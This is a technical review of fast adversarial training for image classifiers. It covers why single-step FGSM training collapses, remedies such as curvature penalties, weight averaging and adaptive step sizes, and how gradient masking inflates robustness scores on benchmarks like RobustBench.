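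The path may be less flat than the 7.5% change in loss makes it look. Training used label smoothing of 0.4, which normally spreads 40% of the target probability evenly over all the classes. With ten classes, the lowest possible cross-entropy is then about 1.44, while uniform guessing gives 2.30. If the measured loss includes the smoothing, a 7.5% change from a loss of 1.9 is 0.14, or about a sixth of the range between perfect answers and guessing. The path also starts from an averaged network, and averaging often lowers the loss by itself, which could hide a real fall in loss between the weights before and after the collapse.

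The argument about averaging is weaker. If weights follow a random walk, the average of their past positions also drifts, with a third of the variance of the current position. The average may look healthy simply because it moves slowly. With the decay rate used here (0.9995), it covers only about 5% of the distance to a new set of weights in 100 batches. But slowness probably isn't the only reason. In logs from 11 other CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed, the averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four runs and never collapsed in the other seven. On CIFAR-100, they eventually collapsed in all nine runs with usable logs.

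### Resetting to the average

If the average stays robust, it can serve as a backup. Pan measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on the validation images after each epoch, and replaces the weights with their average when this accuracy is more than eight points below its best so far. This threshold lies between the largest fall in a healthy run, 6.5 points, and the smallest fall that began a collapse, 9.6 points. In two runs that were identical up to epoch 18, a threshold of eight points led to a final accuracy of 50.61% under AutoAttack, and a threshold of ten led to 7.94%, because the reset came one epoch later, when the average had already begun to lose robustness.

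The reset is part of a larger method that trains the network on single-step examples with two added penalties, which keep its outputs on an altered image close to its outputs on the original. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, and none of four did with them. With resets, the average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%, slightly above the best earlier single-step method in the comparison (50.10%) and level with multi-step PGD training that also averages its weights (50.49%).

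The before-and-after comparison overstates how much the resets helped. Only one of the four runs triggered a reset. The other seed that had collapsed without resets finished at 50.40% without triggering one, so something else must have prevented its collapse. Pan notes that adding measurements to a run changes its random numbers, and therefore which seeds collapse. Four runs without a collapse are also consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The best evidence that resetting helps is a control in which Pan reset one seed at epoch 18 regardless of its validation accuracy. That run finished at 49.99%, while other attempts to prevent collapse, such as changing the loss instead of the weights, ended below 10%.

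The reset doesn't fix plain FGSM training. It gave 38.34% there, about the same as keeping the averaged weights, and without a cap it triggered 68 times in 100 epochs. Pan explains that the drift under plain FGSM has a persistent bias, which eventually shifts the average too.

This seriously limits the explanation as well as the fix. Pan measured the flat path on a network trained with plain FGSM, the case in which the drift turns out to be biased. Random variation between batches has no preferred direction, so something else must be pushing the weights, even if only weakly. The other explanations are mostly proposals for what that influence might be.

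### A shortcut set off by the attack's pattern

A backdoor attack on a classifier adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images, so that the trained network gives a chosen label whenever the trigger appears. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, from April 2026, argues that FGSM can create something similar by accident. If FGSM's changes to cat images share a feature that its changes to truck images lack, the network can learn to recognise the class from the change instead of the picture.

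The paper tests this by tracking the average FGSM direction for each class and penalising the network when the attack on an image comes too close to its class's average. At ε = 16/255, ordinary random-start FGSM training ended with 0% accuracy under 50-step PGD, and adding the penalty raised this to 21%. The penalty also kept training stable for both single-step methods tested, on two networks and two datasets. Two remedies borrowed from work on backdoors also helped. One epoch of training on unaltered images restored a collapsed network's robustness, though the network tended to collapse again later. Penalising weights that are unusually far from their layer's average prevented the collapse in all three runs.

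These results are better evidence that the remedies work than of why they work. A penalty on the attack's direction also changes the network's gradients, and regularising the gradients in other ways can prevent the collapse without reference to triggers. The paper's theory is also hard to reconcile with its own finding that the FGSM directions for different classes were clearly distinct in a robust network but overlapped almost completely after the collapse. The paper explains this by saying that the trigger is only a small part of the perturbation.

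The theory explains why collapsed networks can be more accurate on FGSM images than on unaltered ones, which drift alone does not predict. But *SORA* explains this without a trigger. It argues that the network has fitted its decision boundary around the points that a step of the training size reaches. In a collapsed network trained at 8/255, accuracy under FGSM was high for changes of 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255.

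The backdoor and drift explanations conflict over where the damage is. If unusual weights form a separate pathway for the trigger, repairing a small part of the network should restore much of its robustness. But when Pan reset the most-changed groups of weights to their values before the collapse, accuracy under PGD rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% originally. However, the experiments used different values of ε, and Pan looked at the batches around the collapse, while the backdoor paper examined a network several epochs after it. The weights may first drift to values at which FGSM stops working, and the network may learn the trigger afterwards, when FGSM examples have become easy to recognise. Nobody seems to have tested that order directly.

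### Forgetting what classes share

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) offers an explanation based on the features the network learns. Some features are evidence for several classes, as wheels are for both "car" and "truck". Wheels help the network rule out the other eight CIFAR-10 classes, but in a picture of a car they also raise the score for "truck", so late in training the network can lower its loss by relying on such features less.

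To measure this, Wei and colleagues record how much each internal feature contributes to the score of the correct class, average the results for each class, and add up the cosine similarities between classes, counting negative ones as zero. In multi-step training, the total was 25.6 when the network was most robust, an average of 0.28 for each pair of classes. By the end of training, the total had fallen to 9.0 and robust accuracy had dropped from 47.8% to 42.5%. In single-step training, the total fell to 2.1 after the collapse, when robust accuracy was near zero. Wei and colleagues conclude that both kinds of overfitting involve forgetting shared features.

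This fits robust overfitting better than catastrophic overfitting. The multi-step network lost almost two-thirds of its similarity score but only about five points of robust accuracy, so forgetting of this kind doesn't usually cause a collapse. We would also expect a low score if the attack had already failed, since networks trained without any attack have low scores too. Wei and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, a large enough ε makes training discard shared features. But FGSM already finds the worst case in a linear model, so the proof can't explain why training with one step should be worse than training with many.

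If forgetting shared features explains the collapse, softer labels, which give some credit to similar classes, should help preserve robustness, and in multi-step training they do. For single-step training, the evidence is a before-and-after comparison, which fits almost any account of how the collapse began. Forgetting shared features seems to accompany the collapse, so it is best treated as a complement to the other explanations.

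### Causing the collapse on purpose

All of the evidence so far comes from observing collapses or preventing them. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* causes them by changing the data. The researchers added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, with a different pattern for each of the ten classes, and then trained with FGSM at ε values of 4/255 and 6/255. Both values are small enough that FGSM training works on the original images.

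The result depended on the strength of the pattern, β:

- With β well below ε, the network ignored the pattern and training went normally.
- With β well above ε, the pattern alone was enough for robust classification, and the network relied on it.
- With β close to ε, training collapsed and robust accuracy went to zero.

In the third case, the pattern identifies the class of an unaltered image perfectly but isn't reliable under attack, so a robust network has to combine it with the harder evidence in the picture. To see which a network used, the researchers tested it on images with the patterns removed or assigned to the wrong classes. PGD-trained networks used both the pattern and the picture, while networks trained without an attack used only the pattern. The FGSM-trained network used both until it collapsed at about epoch 8, and then used only the pattern.

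The curvature of the loss suggests how this happens. It rose steeply before epoch 8 in both FGSM and PGD training, so the early rise is not specific to FGSM. PGD training then controlled the curvature, but under FGSM it kept growing until it was about 100 times as high. When the researchers removed from each picture anything that overlapped with the patterns, so that the network no longer had to combine the two, the curvature stayed low and FGSM training didn't collapse at any setting they tried.

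They argue that combining easy and hard features makes the loss more curved, that this curvature eventually causes FGSM to fail, and that the network then goes back to relying on the easy features because nothing penalises it. This could supply the bias missing from Pan's account, since learning to be robust is itself what pushes the network toward a curved loss. The backdoor explanation could still describe what the network learns after FGSM fails.

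It is less certain that the same thing happens with ordinary photographs, where nobody can cleanly separate the easy features from the hard ones. On unmodified CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the curvature changes in a similar way. Removing fine detail from the images prevented the collapse at this ε, raising robust accuracy from 0.0% to 47.0%. This suggests that fine detail supplies some of the easy features. At 16/255, the same filtering made no difference.

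The modified data also produced a collapse that was harder to detect. On a 100-class version of ImageNet with added patterns, PGD could no longer find adversarial examples after the collapse, and only AutoAttack showed that the network wasn't robust. Wong and colleagues recommend checking a batch with PGD after every epoch, but that check would have missed this collapse.

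## Can training be made cheaper without hiding the gradient?

A network trained with single-step attacks loses its robustness when the loss curves so much inside the box that one gradient no longer leads to a damaging change. Using more attack steps can prevent this but takes more computation. The alternative is to keep the attack short and train the network to have a nearly linear loss, so that a short attack works well.

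### Penalising curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa* that adversarial training makes the loss less curved around each image, and that the loss curves most along the direction of its own gradient. Their method, CURE, tries to reduce this curvature without running an attack. It trains on unaltered images and penalises the change in the gradient over a short step in the gradient's direction. CURE would penalise the loss δ − 20δ², on which FGSM failed earlier, because its slope falls from 1 at the image to 0.6 at δ = 0.01. It would not penalise a straight-line loss, whose slope is constant.

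Qin and colleagues retrained CURE on CIFAR-10 and tested it at ε = 8/255. Under a 20-step attack, it had 48.6% accuracy, compared with 56.8% for a PGD-trained network of the same design. Under their strongest attack, which searches separately for each wrong class, CURE had 45.4% and the PGD-trained network 48.8%. CURE was still less robust, but the gap was 3.4 percentage points rather than the 8.2 measured with the weaker attack.

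### The local linearity regulariser

CURE's short step measures bending only near the image. Qin and colleagues instead penalise γ, the largest gap between the loss and its straight-line prediction anywhere in the box. Their justification is the bound given earlier, which follows from splitting the change in loss into the predicted part and the error:

L(x + δ) − L(x) = δ · ∇ₓL(x) + [L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · ∇ₓL(x)]

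The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, and the part in square brackets is never larger than γ, so the loss can change by at most |δ · ∇ₓL(x)| + γ(ε, x). An attacker can therefore raise the loss a lot only if the gradient is large or the loss bends. The training objective penalises both:

L(x) + λ γ(ε, x) + μ |δ* · ∇ₓL(x)|

Here δ* is the point in the box where the straight-line prediction has the largest error, and λ and μ set the strength of the two penalties. For each batch, training starts from a random δ, takes a few gradient steps that increase this error, and then updates the weights. The random start is essential because the error and its gradient are zero at the image itself.

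This search is also approximate, but it fails less easily than a search for high loss. On the curved loss used earlier, 0.4 + 0.4 sin(πδ), a one-step attack lands at δ = 1 and finds no increase in loss, but the prediction error there is 1.26. That error adds to the training loss, so training now penalizes the curvature that made the attack fail.

A crude search can still miss some bends in the loss. If the loss is 0.4 + 0.4 sin²(πδ), its slope at the image is zero and its value at either edge of the box is 0.4, as the slope predicts, but it peaks at 0.8 halfway out. This may be why a single search step wasn't enough in practice. The CIFAR-10 network that reached 44.5% accuracy under the strongest attack was trained with two search steps and a penalty on γ alone (μ = 0). With one search step, the same method reached 1.6%.

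The savings were largest on ImageNet. In 2019, Qin and colleagues trained a network at ε = 4/255 with two search steps per batch, and it reached 47.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 39.7% for 30-step PGD training. It was also more accurate on unaltered images, at 72.7% against 69.2%. Training took 7 hours instead of 36 on 128 of Google's TPU cores. Training time fell proportionally less than the number of attack steps because the penalty contains a gradient, and differentiating that gradient to update the weights takes extra computation.

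The 47.0% comes from only 1,000 test images, so it has a margin of error of about three points. The separate search for each wrong class was too slow to run on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10, that search lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy more than the regularised one's, so the gap on ImageNet is probably real.

The method didn't help at every ε. At 16/255 on ImageNet, with ten search steps, it reached 6.1% robust accuracy, about the same as PGD training (6.3%), but its accuracy on unaltered images was only 51.2%, compared with 64.1% for PGD training. Qin and colleagues suspected that this ε is too large to be a sensible target, since the attack could erase objects and draw faint new ones. Their best CIFAR-10 result, 52.8% under the strongest attack, beat PGD training by three points but apparently needed 15 search steps, so it improved robustness rather than reducing computation.

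### Keeping the gradients parallel

In 2020, Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed penalising changes in the gradient's direction only. Their method, gradient alignment, adds this term to the loss on FGSM examples:

λ [1 − cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η))]

where η is a random change within the box. If the two gradients are parallel, the cosine is 1 and the penalty is zero. If they are at right angles, as they nearly are after a collapse, the penalty is λ. With this term, FGSM training on CIFAR-10 avoided the collapse at every ε they tried, up to 16/255.

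Gradient alignment is slow for a single-step method because, like γ, its penalty contains gradients that the weight update must differentiate. In *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, Li and Yu (2022) measured it at 3.3 minutes per epoch on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.3 for random-start FGSM and 5.4 for seven-step PGD. Their own method penalises the straight-line prediction error at the point a single-step attack reaches. It took 1.5 minutes per epoch and had 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as gradient alignment (44.1%). A version that also keeps the training loss from getting too close to zero reached 45.8%.

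Li and Yu say that their method matches ten-step training in 3% of the training time. Much of that saving comes from running 30 epochs instead of 100. Each epoch also takes about 11% as long as one of the ten-step method in their comparison. That ten-step method had 46.4% accuracy under AutoAttack.

### Noise, step size and number of steps

Some methods change the attack without changing the loss. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that a random start helps by making the perturbation shorter. N-FGSM, a 2022 method, is hard to reconcile with this. It adds random noise of up to 2ε to each pixel value, takes a full signed step of ε, and doesn't clip the result back into the box. If the noise and the step are uncorrelated, the root-mean-square change is √(4/3 + 1) ε, or about 1.5ε. At ε = 8/255 that is 12/255, longer than plain FGSM's perturbation, yet N-FGSM doesn't collapse on CIFAR-10.

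*SORA* attributes this to variety, since noise makes it harder for a network to fit its decision boundary around a single step size. Variety isn't always necessary, because PGD examples moved to the corners of the box work well in training. It may matter more when the attack takes only one step and can't correct a bad direction.

Another approach is to adapt the step size. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* had found that images with large gradients are the most likely to cause a collapse, and its method, ATAS, gives them smaller steps:

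α = 2cε / (c + √v)

Here v is a running average of the squared length of the image's gradient, and c is 0.01. An image whose gradient is close to zero gets a step of nearly 2ε. If the length is typically 0.01, the step is ε, and if it is typically 0.09, the step is 0.2ε. MultiGrad, from 2021, computes gradients at three random starting points and changes only the pixel values whose gradient has the same sign at all three.

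The table gives results from *SORA* for CIFAR-10 networks trained and tested at the same ε. The test attack was ten-step PGD.

| Training method | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 12/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 61.5% | 41.9% | 12.1% ± 9.6 | 8.9% ± 6.3 |
| MultiGrad | 66.5% | 48.2% | 36.7% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 66.4% | 48.7% | 37.5% | 29.2% |
| SORA | 66.9% | 48.6% | 37.3% | 27.1% |

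By comparison, random-start FGSM already fails at 10/255 in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments. The large spread in ATAS's results suggests that only some of its runs collapsed.

Training can also vary the number of attack steps. Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, train with a single-step attack, monitor accuracy under PGD, and switch to PGD training when that accuracy drops. *SORA* points out that the monitoring takes even more time than the slow PGD batches, and suggests replacing it with a warning sign that needs no extra passes through the network.

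### Curvature from a gradient already computed

That warning sign is the cosine mentioned earlier, between the input gradients before and after the attack step. Every single-step method already computes the first gradient. The weight update already sends gradients backwards through the network from the altered image, and continuing one layer further, to the input, gives the second.

The SORA method (second-order adaptive training) uses the same two gradients to choose a step size. Let g be the gradient at the start, p its signs, and H the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. Along the direction p, the loss is approximately

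L(x + αp) ≈ L(x) + α‖g‖₁ + ½α² pᵀHp

If the loss curves downward, this is highest at α* = −‖g‖₁ / pᵀHp. Computing H would be far too slow. But after a trial step of size α, the new gradient is g′ ≈ g + αHp, which gives pᵀHp ≈ (pᵀg′ − ‖g‖₁)/α. Substituting this leaves

α* = α / (1 − pᵀg′/‖g‖₁)

The fraction pᵀg′/‖g‖₁ is the share of the original slope that remains after the step. For the loss δ − 20δ², a trial step of 0.01 reduces the slope from 1 to 0.6, so the formula gives 0.01/(1 − 0.6) = 0.025, which is where the loss peaks.

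During training, SORA sets the step size for each batch from the average of this share over past batches, so it needs no extra passes. It also replaces the α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02, and caps the step size, α*, at 2ε. Each pixel value then moves by a random amount between zero and α*. With ε = 8/255, the cap applies whenever at least 68% of the slope remains.

On CIFAR-10, the step size was almost always at the cap, so the curvature estimate had little effect. SORA was effectively another noisy version of FGSM there, and it performed about as well as N-FGSM. The estimate mattered more on PathMNIST, a set of small microscope images of colorectal tissue. SORA's accuracy there under ten-step PGD was 45.6%, but only 17.2% without the adaptive step size. Removing the random variation in step size lowered accuracy by just 0.2 points, which is some evidence that this variation isn't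 the main reason for SORA's success on this dataset.

Under AutoAttack, SORA had 35.5% accuracy on PathMNIST and N-FGSM had 1.9%. This comparison favours SORA, because its designers used PathMNIST to set two of its three parameters, while the other methods kept their recommended settings. With settings chosen for PathMNIST, N-FGSM's accuracy under ten-step PGD rose from 18.8% to 37.1%, but the same settings reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 48.7% to 39.8%. SORA's fixed settings seem to transfer better between datasets, but raising the constant from 0.02 to 0.05 cut its PathMNIST accuracy from 45.6% to 19.9%.

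PGD training with two steps may offer a better trade-off between compute and robustness than training with one. It needs three pairs of forward and backward passes per batch instead of two, and it reached 40.8% accuracy under AutoAttack on PathMNIST, five points more than SORA.

### Cost and accuracy in 2026

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the networks and training schedules differ. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with each of about twenty methods, using the same settings and three random seeds. They didn't test SORA, so the table also includes figures from the SORA paper, which used a slightly different network. All the accuracies are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack. ELLE penalises nonlinearity in the loss between random points in the box, and NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on original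 and altered images.

| Method | Forward and backward passes per batch | Accuracy in *SORA* | Accuracy in Pan and Yao | Training time in Pan and Yao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 and 2 | 0.0% | 37.3% | 33 minutes |
| FGSM, random start | 2 and 2 | 42.5% | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 32 minutes |
| N-FGSM | 2 and 2 | 44.0% | 47.8% | 32 minutes |
| SORA | 2 and 2 | 43.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Gradient alignment | 3 and 2 | 42.5% | 48.0% | 94 minutes |
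| ELLE | 3 and 2 | 40.6% | 32.5% ± 25.3 | 49 minutes |
| NuAT | 4 and 2 | 45.9% | 50.1% | 49 minutes |
| PGD, two steps | 3 and 3 | 42.3% | not tested | not tested |
| PGD, many steps | 11 and 11 (ten steps) | 46.2% | 50.5% | 117 minutes |

Plain FGSM has 37.3% accuracy in one column and zero in the other because Pan and Yao test the version of each network that did best on validation images, which hides any later collapse. Counting passes can understate training time. Gradient alignment needs only one more forward pass than FGSM but takes almost three times as long. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger pictures and 200 classes, gradient alignment took ten hours, while multi-step PGD training took eight and gave a more robust network.

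Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or exceed multi-step training. On CIFAR-10, this depends on whether the multi-step result includes weight averaging. PGD training had 44.3% accuracy without averaging and 50.5% with it. The second figure is the fairer comparison because all the single-step methods used averaging. The best of them came within half a point of it with about 40% of the training time. One of these, LIET, which Pan and Yao helped design, reached 50.0% in 43 minutes.

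Single-step training has slightly outperformed multi-step PGD on harder datasets. Pan reported in November 2026 that the method with weight resets had 27.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 20.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 26.9% and 19.8% for multi-step PGD with averaging. The resets never triggered on either dataset, so the gains came from the penalties that the method adds to the loss. Training with the method on CIFAR-10 took just over an hour, about half as long as PGD training.

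The strength of these penalties needs tuning for each dataset. With one penalty set to the strength used for CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 11.2% on CIFAR-100 and 7.8% on Tiny-ImageNet. The accuracy of NuAT, which uses the same kind of penalty, fell to 14.4% on CIFAR-100. A few extra runs to find a good value can use up all the compute that a fast method saves.

### Can the penalty itself mask the gradient?

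A gradient penalty gives a network another way to lower its training loss without removing adversarial examples, which is to flatten the loss near each image and let it rise farther out. The term |δ* · ∇ₓL(x)| in Qin and colleagues' objective rewards this, because it is zero when the loss is flat at the image. The γ term penalizes it, because a loss that is flat near the image and steep farther out departs from its linear approximation. But the γ term works only if the search for δ* finds the steep region.

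Pan ran into this problem while designing the penalties, which compare the network's output on the altered image with its output on the original. When Pan used the attack's random starting point instead of the original image, the network could lower the penalty by flattening the loss in exactly the direction the attack follows, and robustness disappeared. The original image works better as a reference because it doesn't depend on the attack.

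ELLE seems to have failed in a similar way, even though it is designed to keep the loss locally linear. In Pan and Yao's three CIFAR-10 runs, its accuracy was 47.2% ± 8.8 under 50-step PGD and 32.5% ± 25.3 under AutoAttack. If two of the runs were about equally robust, the third must have had roughly 37% accuracy under PGD and 3% under AutoAttack. One likely reason is that ELLE checks for curvature between random points, while the loss tends to curve most in adversarial directions. Pan and Yao also chose which version of each network to test by its accuracy under ten-step PGD, which can favour a version with masked gradients.

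PGD results alone therefore can't rule out gradient masking in these methods. For the local linearity regulariser, the best evidence comes from Croce and Hein, who tested Qin and colleagues' most robust CIFAR-10 network with AutoAttack. They measured 52.84% robust accuracy, compared with 52.81% in the original paper. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, so severe masking would probably have caused a large drop in measured accuracy.

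SORA's CIFAR-10 result also looks sound. Its accuracy fell from 48.6% under ten-step PGD to 43.8% under AutoAttack, and a network trained with ten-step PGD fell by about as much, from 50.6% to 46.2%. But on PathMNIST, SORA lost eight points and the PGD-trained network lost fewer than four, so there may be some gradient masking in SORA there. The SORA results for ε = 12/255 and 16/255 are less certain because they come from PGD alone.

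Pan's finished networks passed a stricter check, in which accuracy under AutoAttack's two gradient attacks on the loss was within 0.02 points of accuracy under all four attacks together. But in one run of the underlying method, accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed high on the validation images after robustness on the test set had disappeared. The weight reset relies on that validation accuracy, and Pan knows of no other measurement on validation images that would have revealed the failure.

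## How well has multi-step PGD training held up?

The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with seven-step PGD has lost less than two percentage points of its measured robustness since 2017. They reported 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255. Stronger attacks have since lowered the figure to 44.04%, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, lists no lower result for this network.

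### One network under later attacks

The table shows how the published network did in three sets of tests. Its accuracy on unaltered images ranges from 87.1% to 87.3% across them, so the copies of the network or the test set-ups may differ slightly.

| Test | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| Qin and colleagues, 2019 | Weak 20-step attack | 48.89% |
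| Qin and colleagues, 2019 | Strong attack toward any wrong class | 45.92% |
| Qin and colleagues, 2019 | Strong attack on each wrong class in turn | 44.54% |
| Croce and Hein, 2020 | APGD, cross-entropy | 44.75% |
| Croce and Hein, 2020 | APGD, DLR | 44.28% |
| Croce and Hein, 2020 | FAB | 44.75% |
| Croce and Hein, 2020 | Square | 53.10% |
| Croce and Hein, 2020 | All four (AutoAttack) | 44.04% |

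Croce and Hein's three gradient attacks use different losses and search methods, yet accuracy under them varies by at most half a point. Combining all four attacks lowers accuracy by only another 0.24 points. Square, which uses no gradients, is much weaker than the others, as expected if gradients are useful for finding adversarial examples.

Croce and Hein list the published claim for this network as 47.04%, so the drop is three points by their count. Several other defences in their tables fell much further. Feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and bilateral adversarial training are variants of adversarial training from 2019, and the published robustness claim for each was far higher than for the Mądry network. A fourth defence, also from 2019, restricts the network's internal representations.

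| Defence | Original claim | APGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.04% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.42% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.40% | 36.45% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 69.62% | 26.93% |
| Restricted representations | 32.32% | 8.16% | 0.28% |

Training on altered images is evidently not enough to prevent masking. All three variants of adversarial training were less robust than the 2017 Mądry network they appeared to beat. A better version of PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss wouldn't have exposed this, since APGD with that loss gave slightly higher accuracy than originally claimed. The other attacks cut the variants' accuracy by a further 28 to 43 points, while the choice of loss hardly mattered on the Mądry network.

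### The gap between weak and strong attacks

PGD training can still hide a weakness, even though the drop for one network was small. Qin and colleagues trained their own network with PGD, using a smoother activation function and a different learning-rate schedule. It was much more accurate than the original under weak attacks, but its accuracy fell more under strong ones. The table compares it with two other networks of the same design, one trained with the local linearity regulariser and the other with TRADES. TRADES is a 2019 variant of adversarial training that computes the ordinary loss on unaltered images and adds a penalty when the network's output changes under attack.

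| Training | Weak 20-step attack | Strong attack toward any wrong class | Strong attack on each wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 56.76% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| TRADES | 51.63% | 50.46% | 49.48% |
| Local linearity | 54.24% | 52.99% | 51.13% |

Of the three methods, the PGD-trained network ranks first under the weak attack but last under the strongest, so comparing them with only a weak attack would have led to the wrong choice.

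The drops of 5.64 and 2.18 points mentioned earlier, which Qin and colleagues took as a possible sign of masking, are measured from accuracy under a slightly stronger attack. The PGD-trained network had 54.43% accuracy under that attack.

But most of the PGD-trained network's drop in accuracy has another possible explanation. The strongest attack toward any wrong class left its accuracy at 53.96%, so about nine-tenths of the 5.64-point drop came from attacking each wrong class separately. Separate attacks can matter even when no gradient is masked. Suppose the score of the true class is 2 above the score for "cat" and 3 above the score for "dog". Within the box, an attacker can reduce the lead over "cat" by at most 1.5 and the lead over "dog" by up to 3.5. An attack toward any wrong class moves toward "cat", the nearest rival, and fails to change the label, while an attack aimed at "dog"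 succeeds. This can happen even if all the scores are linear and their gradients are correct everywhere.

The TRADES result also makes gradient masking a less obvious explanation for the gap. That network was trained on a multi-step attack too, with no curvature penalty, but its accuracy fell by only about two points between the weak attack and the strongest. So the gap depends on the training loss as well as on how straight the loss surface is. Whatever the cause, any test of a PGD-trained network should include an attack aimed at each wrong class.

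Recent results are stable when evaluations include such attacks. Pan reports that a ResNet-18 trained with multi-step PGD and weight averaging had 50.51% accuracy under a separate suite of strong attacks based on constraint relaxation, almost the same as the 50.5% under AutoAttack in Pan and Yao's benchmark.

### How the MNIST network hides its weakness

The evidence of masking is clearer for the MNIST network, whose first layer had learned thresholds that turn faint pixels into zeros. Each filter in use scales a pixel value x and compares it with a threshold:

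ReLU(αx − β)

The output is zero until αx exceeds β. The second layer uses only these outputs, so a change that stays below every threshold has no effect on the rest of the network. In its last layer, the network also learned very uneven biases for the ten digits. Mądry and colleagues think these may make it less likely to predict the digits that are easiest to attack.

Thresholds of this kind are a real defence as long as no pixel can cross them, but they are specific to the perturbation limit used in training. The network's accuracy drops sharply soon after ε passes that limit, 0.3, perhaps because many background pixels can then cross a threshold at once.

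An ℓ2 limit exposes the problem more directly because it restricts the total length of the change, which lets the attacker concentrate it on a few pixels. A limit of 4.5 allows the attacker to raise 81 black pixels, about a tenth of a digit's 784, by 0.5 each, since √(81 × 0.25) = 4.5. All 81 would then reach a threshold of 0.5. But when a black pixel's gradient is zero, it gives a gradient attack no indication that raising the pixel would help, which probably explains why PGD overestimated this network's ℓ2 robustness.

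The MNIST network also shows a little gradient masking within the ℓ∞ limit it was trained on. In Croce and Hein's tests at ε = 0.3, the best gradient attacks left it with 90.57% accuracy, while Square, a black-box attack, reduced it to 88.56%. It is a warning sign of masking when a black-box attack beats gradient attacks, but the gap here is only two points and most of the ℓ∞ robustness survives.

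On MNIST, the gradient-free Square attack was the strongest of the four attacks on eight of the nine models tested, and it tied at 0% accuracy on the ninth. On CIFAR-10 at the usual ε, it was strongest on only one model, k-winners-take-all, which is discontinuous by design. Perhaps other MNIST networks also learn thresholds, since the digits are almost black and white and ε is large. Gradient attacks that work well on PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks may therefore work less well on MNIST ones.

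### Limits that better measurement doesn't remove

Even where the measured robustness is real, it applies mainly to the kind of change used in training. RobustBench tests ℓ2 robustness on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.5, which lets an attacker change a single pixel value by 127/255, nearly sixteen times the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Each limit allows changes that the other forbids, so even perfect robustness under one wouldn't guarantee robustness under the other.

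Some protection carries over to kinds of change not used in training. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, replaced the layer that first cuts an image into patches with a few convolutional layers. Together with changes to the training procedure, this made ImageNet networks more robust to the ℓ∞ changes they trained on, and improved their robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes even more. An ℓ1 limit restricts the sum of the sizes of all the changes. *Auto-ART* (2026) recommends testing models under all three kinds of limit, because a model can score well under one and fail under another.

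Adversarial training now reduces accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images less than it did in 2017. The 2017 network was about eight points less accurate on these images than the same network with ordinary training. The best adversarially trained WideResNet now reaches 93.68%, about one point below the 94.78% of the ordinary WideResNet that RobustBench uses for comparison. This gap understates the loss, because the robust network is larger and was trained on hundreds of millions of generated images. Ordinary classifiers can reach almost 100% on CIFAR-10.

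Robust overfitting, the slow decline in robustness on test images, also limits PGD training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows when it begins in a ResNet-18 trained on ten-step PGD. Robust accuracy on test images jumped at epoch 100, when the learning rate first fell, and then declined as training continued. The decline is in true robustness, so improving the test attack will not remove it.

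Stopping training early avoids most of the loss of robustness. The network that Rice, Wong and Kolter released with their study of the problem has 53.42% accuracy on RobustBench, nine points more than the Mądry network. It is also twice as wide, so the difference is not all due to early stopping.

### The best results now

The top-ranked network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) and has 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists it first. But the leaderboard's newest entries date from 2024, so ranking first there doesn't prove that it is the best network.

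One entry, MeanSparse, has a higher AutoAttack score, 75.28%, but that score overstates its robustness. MeanSparse takes a trained network and removes small deviations of its internal features from their averages. Like a threshold, this can make the attacker's gradient zero. BPDA, which substitutes a smoother operation when computing the gradient, reduced the accuracy to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the same network without MeanSparse.

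RobustBench lists three similar cases, including one on its CIFAR-100 leaderboard. In one of the three, the defense adds a neural ODE, a block that computes its output by solving a differential equation. The attack that exposed the defense's weakness used adversarial examples made on the original network.

| Addition to a robust network | Original network | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known attack |
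|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on an earlier network, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

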